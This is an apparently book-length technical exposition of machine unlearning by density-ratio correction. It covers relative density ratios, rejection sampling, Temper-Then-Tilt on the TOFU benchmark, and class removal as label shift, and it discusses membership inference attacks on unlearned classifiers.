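Ratios of densities can be enormous where the denominator is small. Even the ratio of two bell curves can grow without limit. The ratio p_r/p can't, as shown earlier. Yamada and colleagues study the general case, which they call a *relative density ratio*:

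p₁(x) / (α · p₁(x) + (1 − α) · p₂(x)).

The relative density ratio p₁/(αp₁ + (1 − α)p₂) never exceeds 1/α. Let p_r be the density of the retained data, p_f the density of the removed data, and γ the fraction of the data removed. Setting p₁ = p_r, p₂ = p_f and α = 1 − γ gives the ratio needed for unlearning, which is the retained density divided by the original training density and is at most 1/(1 − γ).

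The bound also affects how much data the estimate needs. Yamada and colleagues use the ratio to estimate how far apart two distributions are, and prove that the leading term of the error shrinks as the ratio's maximum falls. In some of their small tests, with 300 points from each distribution, the ordinary ratio was unbounded, while α = 0.5 capped it at 2 and α = 0.95 at about 1.05, and the estimates tended to improve as α rose. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) uses a ratio with an equal mixture in the denominator for the same reason. Most deletions remove a small share of the data, so α is close to 1 and the ratio is nearly flat over most of the distribution.

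The scores of Mohanty and colleagues illustrate the difference. They estimate p_f/p_r, which has no such bound. For the toxic comments, its natural logarithm ranged from −10.9 to 22.7, and the top of that range corresponds to a ratio of about 7 billion. Their guarantee assumes a limit on the size of this logarithm, and the constant that links classification error to ratio error grows exponentially with the limit. Converting to

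p_r/p = 1/((1 − γ) + γ · p_f/p_r)

brings every value between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). It then hardly matters whether the classifier puts p_f/p_r at a million or a billion, unless the old model generates such examples very often.

Yamada and colleagues also offer an estimator that needs no neural network. It models the ratio as a weighted sum of Gaussian functions and finds the weights that minimise the squared error, which only requires solving a system of linear equations. Any such estimator could replace the classifier in the framework.

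### From the ratio to new samples

A ratio tells us how much more or less often the old model should produce each example. Kong and Alfeld put this into effect with *rejection sampling*:

1. Draw a candidate y from the old model.
2. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1.
3. Keep y if ρ(y) > B · u. Otherwise discard it and start again.

The constant B must be at least the largest ratio. A candidate y survives with probability ρ(y)/B, so the surviving samples follow the old distribution multiplied by the ratio. For the picture company, B = 1.25 makes the survival rates equal to the retention probabilities, so the filter removes generated pictures at the same rates as the company removed training pictures.

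About one candidate in B survives, so setting B too high wastes computation. But if B is too low, the result is distorted, because candidates with ratios above B all survive with certainty, even though those with higher ratios should survive more often.

The limit of 1/(1 − γ) applies to the true distributions, but the ratio between two trained models can exceed it. Kong and Alfeld derive a bound for stable training algorithms. If removing one example raises the model's density at any point by at most a factor of e^ε, then removing N′ examples raises it by at most a factor of e^(N′ε). This bound soon becomes too large to be practical. With ε = 0.01 and 400 deletions, B would have to be about 55, and the sampler would discard about 54 of every 55 candidates.

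Language models don't need B, because they choose each token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed vocabulary. Block and colleagues first flatten the old model's probabilities, a step called tempering. They then multiply the probability of each possible next token by the classifier's estimate of its retention probability, and rescale the results to sum to one.

Both approaches leave the old parameters unchanged, so anyone who has them can run the model without the filter. Both therefore suit a company that offers its model only through its own servers better than one that publishes the parameters.

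### What the theory guarantees

Let p̂ denote the model trained on all N examples, p̂_r the retrained model, and ρ̂ the estimated density ratio. Kong and Alfeld's two approximation theorems compare ρ̂ · p̂ with p̂_r. They assume that the density ratio is bounded, that the number of deletions is much smaller than N, and that the training algorithm is *consistent*, meaning that its output approaches the true distribution as the dataset grows.

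The first theorem uses a strong form of consistency. With probability at least 1 − δ_N, the learned density must be within a factor c_N of the true density at every point, where c_N approaches 1 and δ_N approaches 0 as N grows. Then some estimate ρ̂ exists for which, with probability at least 1 − 2(δ_N + δ_{N−N′}),

∫ |ρ̂(x) · p̂(x) − p̂_r(x)| dx ≤ 4(c_N + c_{N−N′} − 2).

The left side is twice the total variation distance. If both factors are 1.05, the bound is 0.4, so the total variation distance is at most 0.2. If both factors are 1.25, the bound is 2, which holds for any two distributions. The theorem is therefore informative only for a model that is accurate to within about 25% everywhere, including on its rarest outputs.

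The second theorem gives the weaker bound described earlier, in which errors on rare examples count for little. It only asks that the total error, ∫ |p̂(x) − p(x)| dx, be at most ε_N with probability 1 − δ_N, and the bound holds with the same probability as in the first theorem:

∫ p̂(x) · |ρ̂(x) · p̂(x) − p̂_r(x)| dx ≤ 2(ε_{N−N′} + B · ε_N),

where B is now the largest value of p_r/p. The proof treats the limit on the total error as if it applied at every single point. That is harmless for probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, but a density can be much higher than 1. For densities the right side needs a further factor, the highest value of p̂, and this can be very large for a model that has memorised some of its examples.

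Both theorems guarantee that a good ρ̂ exists, but not that a particular classifier or network will find it. The proofs construct ρ̂ by training a consistent learner once on the full data and once on the retain set, then taking the ratio of the resulting densities. This requires training on the retain set, so it only saves work if that learner takes much less compute to train than the original model.

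### The experiments of 2022

Kong and Alfeld first tested the classifier on points in a plane, where they could compute the correct ratio. They drew 400 points from eight Gaussian clusters arranged in a circle, then deleted each point in four of the clusters with a fixed probability. A probability of 20% removes about 40 points. The generative model was a kernel density estimate with a bandwidth of 0.1. They drew a batch of samples from the corrected model and another from the retrained one, computed the average log-ratio of each batch, and repeated this 250 times to see whether the two sets of averages differed.

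The corrected model could not be distinguished from the retrained one for a wide range of kernel classifier widths. The estimated ratio was most accurate when the width was close to 0.1. Classifiers using 20 or fewer nearest neighbours did about as well, but logistic regression did worse in early trials. Results weakened as the deletions grew, and were slightly worse on a checkerboard pattern. The setup favours the method, because a kernel classifier of width 0.1 reproduces the correct ratio by construction. The method's tolerance of a moderately wrong width is therefore more informative than its accuracy near 0.1.

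The second set of experiments used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network, the discriminator, can't tell from real ones. For both MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), Kong and Alfeld tested eight deletions, each removing between 10% and 40% of the images with even labels or of those with odd labels. They trained the original and retrained GANs for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, and the ratio network for 40. They set B to 10, generated 50,000 images from each model, and labeled them with an existing classifier. They repeated the procedure with five random seeds.

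The corrected model produced fewer images of the reduced classes, and its label frequencies came close to the retrained model's. On MNIST, the results varied more between seeds when the deleted digits were odd.

The method takes 40 epochs instead of 200 for a deletion, but the overall savings are less clear because sampling then takes more compute. The true density ratio in these deletions is never above about 1.25, so an ideal filter would need at most 62,500 candidates to produce 50,000 images. With B = 10, the filter needs around 500,000. For a heavily used model, the extra sampling compute could exceed the compute saved on deletion.

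Label frequencies are also a weak measure of unlearning. A filter that discarded a fixed share of even digits, without using any information about the deleted images, would have done just as well. These experiments therefore support the claim that the method can correct the proportions of broad classes, but not that it removes the influence of particular images. Kong and Alfeld also developed a statistical test for whether a model has had data deleted. They warn that ratio estimation may be too hard on large modern datasets.

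### When only some retained data are available

The formulas so far assume that the classifier sees removed and retained examples in their true proportions. Developers often use the whole forget set with only a sample of the retain set, which makes removals look more common than they were. Block and colleagues derive a correction. Let μ be the share of removed examples in the classifier's training data, and g(x) the classifier's probability that x is a retained example. By Bayes' rule,

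g(x)/(1 − g(x)) = (1 − μ) · p_r(x) / (μ · p_f(x)).

Solving this for p_f and substituting it into the mixture p = (1 − γ)p_r + γp_f gives

p_r(x)/p(x) = μ · g(x) / ((μ − γ) · g(x) + γ(1 − μ)).

When μ = γ, this reduces to g(x)/(1 − γ), the simple formula.

Suppose the picture company still has all 200 deleted pictures but only a random 200 of the 800 retained ones, so μ = 0.5 but γ is still 0.2. On average, the retained sample contains 120 landscapes, 65 animals and 15 portraits.

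| | Removed | Retained in sample | g | Share without correction | Share with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landscapes | 20 | 120 | 0.857 | 67.6% | 60% |
| Animals | 40 | 65 | 0.619 | 29.3% | 32.5% |
| Portraits | 140 | 15 | 0.097 | 3.1% | 7.5% |

The correction makes the shares match those of the 800 retained pictures. Without it, the company would generate fewer than half as many portraits as it should.

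Kong and Alfeld's double counting is a special case of the same adjustment. Including every retained example twice changes the forget share from γ to μ = γ/(2 − γ), and substituting this value into Block and colleagues' formula again gives (1 − f)/(1 + f). Another option is to restore the true proportions by reweighting, which here means counting each of the company's 200 retained pictures four times during training. Mohanty and colleagues instead weight the two classes equally during training and restore the true odds afterwards. When they checked this on the toxic comments, the resulting probabilities agreed well with the observed frequencies.

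Like the subtraction, the correction needs γ, which Block and colleagues assume is available from the original training run. The retained sample must also be random. An archive that holds only the most recent pictures would bias the ratio, and the formula provides no way to detect this.

Small samples add noise to the estimated ratio where removals were heaviest. The company's sample would typically contain 12 to 18 portraits rather than exactly 15, which puts the estimated ratio between 0.32 and 0.42.

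These estimators avoid retraining, but they are not source-free because they still need some of the original training data. The correction for subsampling only reduces the number of retained examples they need.

A generative model could supply a substitute. A classifier could learn to tell the old model's own samples from the forget set, which gives an estimate of p_f/p, and then

p_r(x)/p(x) = (1 − γ · p_f(x)/p(x)) / (1 − γ).

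This approach needs no retained data, but it is equivalent to the earlier subtraction and can also give negative values when the old model is wrong.

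## When the removed data are sharply concentrated

Suppose a language model's training set contained hundreds of near-identical copies of one private letter, and the model can now recite it. A forget set of those copies covers a tiny region of the space of possible texts, so p_f has a high, narrow peak there. The classifier-based correction multiplies the old model's probabilities by an estimated retention probability. If that estimate is 0.2% where it should be zero, the old model's peak shrinks 500-fold, but a tall enough peak will still stand out. Block and colleagues analyse this problem and propose Temper-Then-Tilt, which flattens the old model's distribution before applying the classifier.

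### Retain Error and Forget Error

Write p̂_r for an estimate of the post-removal distribution. Its *Retain Error* is the KL divergence from the correct distribution:

KL(p_r ‖ p̂_r) = average of ln(p_r(z)/p̂_r(z)) over examples z drawn from p_r.

Because the average is over retained examples, it is almost unaffected by what the estimate does elsewhere. A model that was perfect except for reproducing the letter once in every thousand outputs would have a Retain Error of only about 0.001.

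The *Forget Error* covers that blind spot by averaging over the forget distribution:

average of |p_r(z) − p̂_r(z)| over examples z drawn from p_f.

The Forget Error rises if the estimate leaves too much or too little probability on the forgotten data. For continuous data it is a difference between densities, so it can be far above 1, and its size depends on the units of measurement. It is easiest to interpret when compared with the Forget Error of the untouched model.

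### What plain reweighting guarantees

Let δ be the classifier's *excess risk*, meaning its average loss minus the loss of the best possible classifier. Block and colleagues prove that

δ ≥ (1 − γ) · KL(p_r ‖ p̂_r) + γ · KL(p_f ‖ p̂_f),

where p̂_f is the estimate of the forget distribution that the same classifier implies. Neither term can be negative, so dropping the second gives

Retain Error ≤ δ/(1 − γ).

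For the Forget Error, they replace p_f(z) by its highest value, the peak density M. That leaves the total difference between p_r and p̂_r, which a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits to the square root of twice the KL divergence. Therefore

Forget Error ≤ M · √(2δ/(1 − γ)).

For an excellent classifier with δ = 0.0001, a forget fraction of 0.05 and a peak density of 1,000, the Retain Error is at most about 0.0001, but the bound on the Forget Error is about 14.5.

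A bound can be high just because the proof is loose, so Block and colleagues also construct a case in which the error really does grow with the peak. The retained and forgotten data do not overlap, and p_f is uniform over its region. The classifier is perfect on retained data but gives every forgotten example a retention probability of ε = 1 − e^(−δ/γ), which makes its excess risk exactly δ. The Forget Error is then

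M · γε / (1 − γ + γε),

which is close to M · δ/(1 − γ) when δ is small. With the same numbers, ε is 0.002 and the Forget Error is about 0.105. This is far below 14.5, because it depends on δ and not on its square root, but it also doubles whenever the peak density doubles.

The untouched model would have a Forget Error of 50 in this case, so the correction reduces it about 475-fold. The corrected model produces something from the forget region about once in 9,500 outputs, compared with once in 20 before. The sharpness of the peak doesn't affect that frequency, but it does affect how varied the leaked material is. If the forget set is spread over thousands of records, each one will appear very rarely, but if it consists of copies of one letter, all the leaked outputs will reproduce that letter.

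Block and colleagues describe tempering as necessary for concentrated distributions, but this theorem does not show that it is. It proves that some classifier with low excess risk leaves a tall peak, not that a trained classifier will. In the constructed case, rounding every retention probability below 1% down to zero would also remove the leak completely.

### Why flattening first helps

Temper-Then-Tilt uses the estimate

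p̂_r(z) ∝ p(z)^(1/T) · f̂(z),

where f̂ is the classifier's retention probability and T is a temperature of at least 1. At T = 1 this is plain reweighting. At T = 2 the first factor is a square root, so an output that was 10,000 times as likely as another becomes only 100 times as likely. The order of the outputs does not change. Of all distributions within a given KL divergence of p, the tempered one has the highest entropy, meaning that it is the most spread out.

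Suppose there are five possible next tokens, and after a question about deleted data the old model gives the memorised token 98% probability and each of the others 0.5%, a ratio of 196 to 1. The classifier's retention probabilities are 10% for the memorised token and 90% for the others, which reduces the ratio only by a factor of 9. Tempering with T = 2.5 first lowers the ratio to 8.3, so the classifier's factor of 9 is then enough to make the memorised token less likely than each of the others.

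After a question about retained data, the old model is equally confident in the correct token, and the classifier gives all five tokens 90%.

| | Memorised token, deleted data | Correct token, retained data |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 98% | 98% |
| Classifier only | 84% | 98% |
| Tempering at T = 2.5, then classifier | 19% | 67% |
| Classifier raised to the power 2.5, no tempering | 17% | 98% |

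The third row also shows the cost. Tempering flattens everything the model knows, including what it should keep.

The last row is an older alternative called sharpening, which raises the classifier's output to a power and leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Because p^(1/T) · f̂ equals (p · f̂^T)^(1/T), tempering the model first is the same as sharpening the classifier and then flattening the result, so both methods rank the tokens in the same order. Sharpening does better in this example, but only because the classifier's estimates are the same for all five tokens of the retained answer. Sharpening would exaggerate any differences between them. Block and colleagues reject sharpening because the Forget Error would still grow in proportion to the peak density.

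Their bound for the tempered estimate grows more slowly:

Forget Error ≤ (1 − 1/T) · b + O(M^(1/T) · δ^(1/(2k))),

where k is at least T and depends on how quickly the tails of p fall away. The quantity b measures the bias that tempering would cause even with a perfect classifier. The bias vanishes if the retained and forgotten data do not overlap, and can be large if they do.

When all possible outputs lie in a bounded region, k can equal T, and the second term is roughly (M√δ)^(1/T), ignoring constants. In the running example M√δ is 10, and setting T = 2 reduces the term to about 3.2. But if M√δ were 0.01, setting T = 2 would raise the term to 0.1. Tempering therefore helps when the peak is sharp relative to the quality of the classifier, and can do harm otherwise.

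Flattening always increases the error on retained data. Tempering a bell curve at T = 2 doubles its variance, which by itself produces a Retain Error of about 0.097, roughly 900 times the bound for plain reweighting in the running example. At T = 3, the error is about 0.216.

Block and colleagues checked these predictions on one-dimensional bell curves, with 10% of the data in the forget set and results averaged over 200 trials. When the forget distribution was extremely narrow, with a peak density of about 400, the Forget Error kept falling as they raised T from 1 to 3. At a peak density of about 13, it fell and then rose. When the forget distribution was as wide as the retained one, no tempering (T = 1) worked best. More data also made tempering less useful, and with 400 training examples, T = 1 was best even at a peak density of about 13. The Retain Error rose with T throughout.

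### The version for language models

For a language model, the method freezes all the original parameters and adds one small component, a linear *head*. The model computes a vector, called a hidden state, for each token it reads. The method averages the hidden states from the final layer, compresses the average to 20 numbers, and expands these into a retention probability for every token in the vocabulary. At each step of generation, these probabilities replace f̂ in the formula above.

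Each training example for the head consists of some text, the token that came next, and a label, "retain" or "forget". The loss uses only the retention probability of that token. For all other tokens, the head has to generalise from other contexts.

This matters most for questions about a deleted person. If no retained example mentions that person, the retained data do not determine p_r(y | x) for those questions, just as the bank could not estimate default rates in the country after deleting all its loans there. A retrained model would rely on what it had learned about other people. The corrected model's answer depends on how the head extends its estimates to tokens it was never trained on in that context, which none of the theorems covers.

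### The TOFU benchmark

Nobody can compute the Forget Error of a language model, because it is an average over too many possible texts. Block and colleagues therefore test their method on TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark that Maini, Feng and colleagues introduced in *TOFU* (2024). *UnlearningSoup* (2026) counts it among the most widely used for language models. It contains 4,000 questions and answers that GPT-4 wrote about 200 invented authors, 20 for each. A researcher fine-tunes a language model on all of them and then tries to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. Since the authors are invented, the model cannot have learned about them anywhere else. The retrained model is the same pretrained model fine-tuned on only the remaining authors, which takes little enough compute that researchers can produce it for comparison.

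The main score starts from the *truth ratio*, which compares a model's belief in wrong and right answers. One question asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and a wrong answer with the same wording says romance. For each question,

truth ratio = (average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length)) / P(right answer)^(1/length).

The average covers five wrong answers, and the exponent keeps long answers from scoring lower only because they contain more tokens. The right answer is a paraphrase, so that memorising the original wording is not enough to lower the ratio. A model that has learned about the author will usually have a low ratio.

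*Forget quality* then compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. It applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the two models' truth ratios on all the forget-set questions, which measures the largest gap, D, between their cumulative distributions. The score is the test's p-value, approximately 2 · exp(−n · D²) for n questions. A score near 1 means the test detected no difference, which doesn't prove that there is none. By convention, a score below 0.05 means the two models are distinguishable.

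Forget quality does not measure the percentage of information removed, and its scores are not comparable across removal sizes. A gap of 0.1 gives a score of about 0.27 with 200 questions but only 0.04 with 400. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that the score also depends significantly on which wording of the right answer the test uses.

To measure usefulness, Block and colleagues introduce *MU-ROUGE*, the harmonic mean of ROUGE-L recall over questions about the retained authors, real authors and general facts. ROUGE-L recall is the share of the correct answer's words that also appear, in the same order, in the model's answer.

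### Results on Llama 3.1 8B

They tested Temper-Then-Tilt and ten other methods on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and averaged the results over five runs. The strongest of the other methods were NPO, which fine-tunes the model to make the removed answers less likely than they were under the original model, and SimNPO, a simpler version without the comparison to the original model.

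| Removal | Method | Forget quality | MU-ROUGE | Probability of correct retained answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 0.000 | 0.948 | 0.991 |
| 5% | NPO | 0.793 | 0.713 | 0.779 |
| 5% | SimNPO | 0.745 | 0.786 | 0.830 |
| 5% | Temper-Then-Tilt | 0.914 | 0.900 | 0.415 |
| 10% | NPO | 0.185 | 0.521 | 0.602 |
| 10% | SimNPO | 0.536 | 0.840 | 0.870 |
| 10% | Temper-Then-Tilt | 0.671 | 0.899 | 0.423 |

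Temper-Then-Tilt had the best forget quality at both sizes. Its median score fell from 0.924 to 0.758 at 10%, but these scores correspond to largest gaps of about 0.055 and 0.048, so the match was slightly closer for the larger removal.

Temper-Then-Tilt leads SimNPO at 10% mostly because it is more reliable. SimNPO's five scores ranged from 0.003 to 0.967, and without the worst run its average would be 0.669, almost the same as Temper-Then-Tilt's average of 0.671. Temper-Then-Tilt scored 0.758 in four runs and 0.322 in the other. A company that can make only one attempt would still have reason to prefer the more consistent method.

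Forget quality depended strongly on the temperature T. At 5% removal, it was 0.000 at T = 1, 0.008 at 1.5, 0.586 at 2, 0.914 at 2.5 and 0.458 at 3. Plain reweighting with a classifier, the method of the previous section, is the T = 1 case, so it failed on this task.

However, part of the improvement may have come from tempering alone. Tempering brings the probabilities of all answers closer together, which pushes truth ratios towards 1 whether or not the classifier identified the right data. The ratios also moved on the retained authors, where a score for preferring right answers to wrong ones fell from 0.531 to 0.461. A run with tempering but no classifier would separate the two effects.

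The choice of temperature also relied on information that a company unlearning data in practice would not have. Block and colleagues chose each method's settings by forget quality, which requires a retrained model to measure. Without one, the company would have to guess the temperature, and forget quality differed between temperatures of 2 and 2.5 by 0.33 at 5% removal and by 0.48 at 10%.

### What the correction costs

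The head has 2.65 million parameters, about 0.03% of the 8.03 billion that full fine-tuning adjusts. The language model never changes, so its hidden states need to be computed only once. Training the head on stored hidden states took 5.1 seconds for the 5% removal and 7.4 seconds for the 10% on a single GPU, not counting the initial pass through the language model. A version that repeated this pass in each of its 100 epochs took 216 and 431 seconds, so a single pass should add about 2 to 4 seconds. NPO took 1,270 and 1,140 seconds, and SimNPO took 456 and 904.

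The main drawback is that the model becomes less confident in correct answers about retained authors. Their average per-token probability fell from 0.991 to about 0.42, and the loss compounds over a sentence. A model that samples its output has a 91% chance of reproducing a given ten-token answer exactly at 0.991 per token, but only about a 1 in 6,600 chance at 0.415, although many of the other outputs could be acceptable paraphrases.

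MU-ROUGE does not capture this loss, because Block and colleagues generated the answers with *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most likely token, and tempering does not change which token that is. They prefer MU-ROUGE to TOFU's standard utility score because the standard score can rise without any improvement in the generated text, and can even exceed the original model's. Their objection is reasonable, but the standard score does include answer probabilities, and Temper-Then-Tilt scored 0.612 on it at both sizes, below SimNPO's 0.653 and 0.662. An operator who samples from the model would probably notice the difference.

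The small decline in MU-ROUGE has another cause, which must be the classifier, because tempering alone can't change a greedy answer. At 5% removal, recall fell from 0.949 to 0.853 on real authors but only from 0.995 to 0.983 on retained authors. The classifier was trained only on invented authors, and its errors on real ones affect the model's answers more once the model's own probabilities are flatter.

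Greedy decoding can also hide remnants of the forgotten data. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (*Leak@k*, 2025) asked unlearned models the same question many times with ordinary sampling and scored the most revealing answer. For almost all the existing methods they tested, leakage rose sharply with the number of attempts. In the five-token example above, a 19% chance of the memorised token on each attempt gives an 87% chance of seeing it at least once in ten. Such results should be compared with those of a retrained model, which can also guess correctly. In one of their examples, a retrained model gave the right number for a renamed bus route in one of 64 attempts.

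### The old model remains

As with Kong and Alfeld's filter, anyone who obtains the original parameters can run the old model without the correction. A company that uses Temper-Then-Tilt to honour an erasure request therefore still stores a model that can reproduce the deleted records.

A developer can reduce this problem by training the correction into the parameters. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, did so with a related method that uses two small language models in place of a classifier. For TOFU, they took two published models, one already fine-tuned on all the authors and the other on the retained authors only. The large model's next-token probabilities are then multiplied by

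[q(token | text) / p(token | text)]^α,

where q is the small model without the forgotten data, p is the one with them, and α sets the strength. *UCD* (2025), which describes an earlier method of this kind, proves that the correction recovers the retrained model exactly if the log-probability differences between the small models are proportional to those between the large ones. Real models will satisfy this only approximately.

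Merchant and Levy then fine-tuned the large model to imitate its own corrected output on the forget set, a procedure called distillation. On a TOFU score that combines forgetting, privacy and usefulness, the retrained model and the undistilled correction both scored 0.78, the distilled model scored 0.73, and the best earlier method they tested scored 0.67. After distillation, the developer can delete the old parameters and no longer has to run the small models, which add about 25% to the computation when two 1-billion-parameter models accompany one of 8 billion. Temper-Then-Tilt's output could presumably be distilled too, but the new model would also learn the flattened probabilities.

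Like Temper-Then-Tilt, Divergence Decoding needs retained data, because one of its small models is trained on the retain set. TOFU supplies the exact retain set, but Maini and colleagues acknowledge that finding one will be difficult in practice, and suggest that a future version of the benchmark could forbid methods from using it.

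## Removing a whole class as a label shift

The corrections so far required estimating the density ratio from retained examples. Deleting an entire class from a classifier's training data makes that step unnecessary, because an example's retention probability is known to be 0 if its label is the removed class, c, and 1 otherwise. This is an extreme case of label shift, in which the frequency of class c falls to zero and the distribution within every other class stays the same.

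The earlier correction for a classifier multiplies p(y | x) by P(retained | x, y) / P(retained | x). For any remaining label y, the numerator is 1, and the denominator is the probability that x does not belong to class c. Therefore

p_r(y | x) = p(y | x) / (1 − p(c | x)),

and class c gets a probability of zero. Everything on the right is an output of the old classifier. The formula needs no retain set, no forget set and no forget fraction. It doesn't need p(x) either, which was the missing quantity when the bank had to delete 60 particular loans.

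Suppose a classifier gives a picture probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.18 for dog and 0.12 for car, and we have to remove the cat class. Dividing the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.30, gives 0.60 for dog and 0.40 for car. Sharing the cat's 0.70 equally between them would give 0.53 and 0.47. Only the first method follows from Bayes' rule, because learning that the picture is not a cat gives no reason to change the odds between dog and car.

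### One rule, several methods

A neural classifier computes a score called a *logit* for each class. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all to give probabilities. Deleting the logit of class c before the softmax produces exactly the rescaled probabilities above.

Lowering that logit by a constant β has a similar effect. It multiplies the odds of class c by e^(−β), which is the right correction when a random share e^(−β) of the class remains. If the bank deleted half its defaulted loans, β would be 0.69. Removing a class completely would require an infinite β, but β = 15 corresponds to keeping one example in 3.3 million.

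Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on ResNet-18, a standard image network, in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*. The network's last layer adds a constant, the *bias*, to each class's logit, and the researchers subtracted 15 from the bias of one CIFAR-10 class. Accuracy on that class fell from 93.2% to zero, while accuracy on the other nine rose from 95.5% to 96.1% because the network could no longer mistake their images for the removed class.

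Zheng and colleagues offer their method, BiasShift, as a warning. It changes a single number, yet it does very well on the usual measures of class unlearning, which are accuracy on the removed class, accuracy on the remaining classes and running time. BiasShift is an almost exact correction for label shift, but they describe it as a shortcut and object that it leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

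Linear filtration, an early closed-form method, is also the same rule. Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed it for systems such as face recognition, where one person may own all the data in a class. The method computes the average logits for each class, then finds a linear map that sends the removed class's average to a chosen vector and leaves the other averages unchanged except for dropping the removed class's entry. The model's operator multiplies this map into the weights of the last layer and can then delete the old weights.

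The simplest choice of vector amounts to cutting out the removed class's output. Baumhauer and colleagues prefer a version called normalising filtration, which also raises the remaining logits for images of the removed class, because those logits tend to be unnaturally low. To compare the two, they trained 100 small networks on all of CIFAR-10 and removed the airplane class from each, then trained 100 more without airplanes. An attacker saw the logits for one airplane image and had to say which group the network came from. The attacker was correct about 80% of the time with the simple cut and about 57% with normalising filtration, where guessing would give 50%.

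Normalising filtration did not change any predicted labels, because for any given image it adds the same number to every remaining logit, and the softmax cancels such additions. The resulting probabilities are therefore identical to those from proportional rescaling, and the extra protection matters only against someone who can see the raw logits. The method also needs some examples from every class to estimate the averages, although ten per class were enough for most of the benefit.

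Peng, Gunamardi and colleagues (2026), in *OSR*, propose a filter for the output probabilities that looks more elaborate. Output Space Redistribution first averages the classifier's outputs over some examples of the removed class. It subtracts from each new output its component along that average, which leaves a small residue s in the removed class's entry. Apart from a final normalisation, the result is

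(1 − s) · [rescaled probabilities] + s · [a fixed pattern for the removed class].

If the average output for cat pictures were 0.90 cat, 0.07 dog and 0.03 car, s would be about −0.01 for the picture in the example, and the filter's output would stay within one percentage point of 0.60 and 0.40. When the classifier is usually confident, Output Space Redistribution is proportional rescaling with a small adjustment.

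### Why a retrained network can disagree

The formula is exact for the true probabilities, but a network's outputs are least reliable on images of the removed class. The original network is usually almost certain about these images. Suppose it gives a picture 0.999 for cat, 0.0009 for dog and 0.0001 for car. Removing cat and rescaling gives 0.90 for dog and 0.10 for car, so the result depends entirely on how the network split the remaining 0.001. The usual loss for a picture labelled "cat" depends only on the probability of cat, so any other split would have given the same loss.

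The retrained network has a different problem because its training data contained no cats. Like the bank's model after every country loan was deleted, it has to extrapolate, and it tends to label cats as a class that looks similar. *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and Sundaram, 2025) found that a network trained on CIFAR-10 without automobiles mostly labels them as trucks.

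Peng and colleagues used their filter to remove one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18, then computed the KL divergence between the filtered network's outputs and those of a retrained network. The divergence averaged 0.18 on images of the remaining classes and 1.08 on those of the removed class. Some of this divergence is ordinary variation between training runs, but they do not report how much two retrained networks diverge. This variation probably accounts for most of the divergence on the remaining classes, because the filtered outputs there differed from the original network's by only 0.003.

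### An attack through the neighbouring class

Wang and colleagues turned this disagreement into a membership inference attack. The attacker uses test images of every class except automobiles to train a simple classifier that recognises trucks from the model's confidence in "truck" alone. The attacker then applies the classifier to images of automobiles. If the model was retrained without automobiles, the classifier labels almost all of them as trucks. If it rejects many of them, the model probably saw automobiles during training and was later changed to suppress them.

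A later version of the paper, retitled *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, runs the attack without access to the training data. The attacker trained one comparison model on separate images. The retrained model scored 83.1, and a successful unlearning method should score close to that. Fine-tuning on the retained classes scored 66.8, and training on random labels scored 26.1. SalUn, which changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set, scored 2.1, although it had done well on the usual membership test.

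Proportional rescaling does not fully pass either. In the main experiment, where the retrained model scored 90.1, fine-tuning a network towards the rescaled probabilities gave 47.2. Wang and colleagues therefore tilt the target towards similar classes:

q(y | x) ∝ [p(y | x) / (1 − p(c | x))] · exp(β · s_y).

Here s_y measures how similar class y is to the removed class, and β now sets the strength of the tilt. In the cat example, a tilt that favoured dog over car by two to one would change 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.75 and 0.25. The method computes s_y from the last layer, which holds a vector of weights for each class. It compresses these vectors to 32 dimensions, measures the angle between the removed class's vector and each of the others, and converts the angles into scores that add up to one.

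The tilted target raised the attack score from 47.2 to 82.1, while accuracy on the remaining classes was 94.3%, compared with 94.6% after retraining. The tilt was mild, however, giving trucks a weight of 0.15, compared with 0.11 if all nine remaining classes had equal weight.

Results in the paper's first version, which used no tilt, suggest that the fine-tuning procedure matters at least as much as the tilt. Fine-tuning the whole network towards the rescaled target left 51% of automobiles failing to pass as trucks, while fine-tuning only two layers left 3%, close to the retrained model's 0.1%. The tilt is one way to imitate a retrained model, but these results do not show that it is necessary.

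Computing the tilt requires no retained data, since the similarities come from the model's own weights. But the loss that Wang and colleagues minimise in the later version includes retained examples, so the score of 82.1 doesn't show how well the tilt would work with the forget set alone. They also tried measuring similarity separately for each image, using class averages from the training data. This needed more data and scored only 65.6.

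The first version also compared models by the total variation distance between their predictions and the retrained model's, averaged over images of the removed class. Fine-tuning two layers gave 0.023, fine-tuning the whole network 0.025 and gradient ascent 0.048. This measure can miss differences that the attack reveals. The two fine-tuning methods score almost the same, even though one let nearly all automobiles pass as trucks and the other only half. The later version drops the measure.

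A stronger attack in the first version trains several unlearned and several retrained models for comparison. It could still distinguish the best unlearned model from a retrained one 68% of the time.

The experiments covered MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and accuracy on the remaining classes generally stayed close to the retrained model's. But accuracy on a single class can fall sharply without changing the average much. When Wang and colleagues removed willow trees from CIFAR-100, accuracy on maple trees fell from 73% to 47%. Rescaling alone cannot have caused this drop, because it preserves the order of the remaining classes and so never makes a correct answer wrong. The drop must have come from fine-tuning, which also changed how the network responds to images that resemble willows.

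### Choosing a target for fine-tuning

Many methods fine-tune the old network until it produces the corrected outputs itself, so that no filter is needed. If only the forget set is available, the main choice is which probabilities the network should learn to output for those examples.

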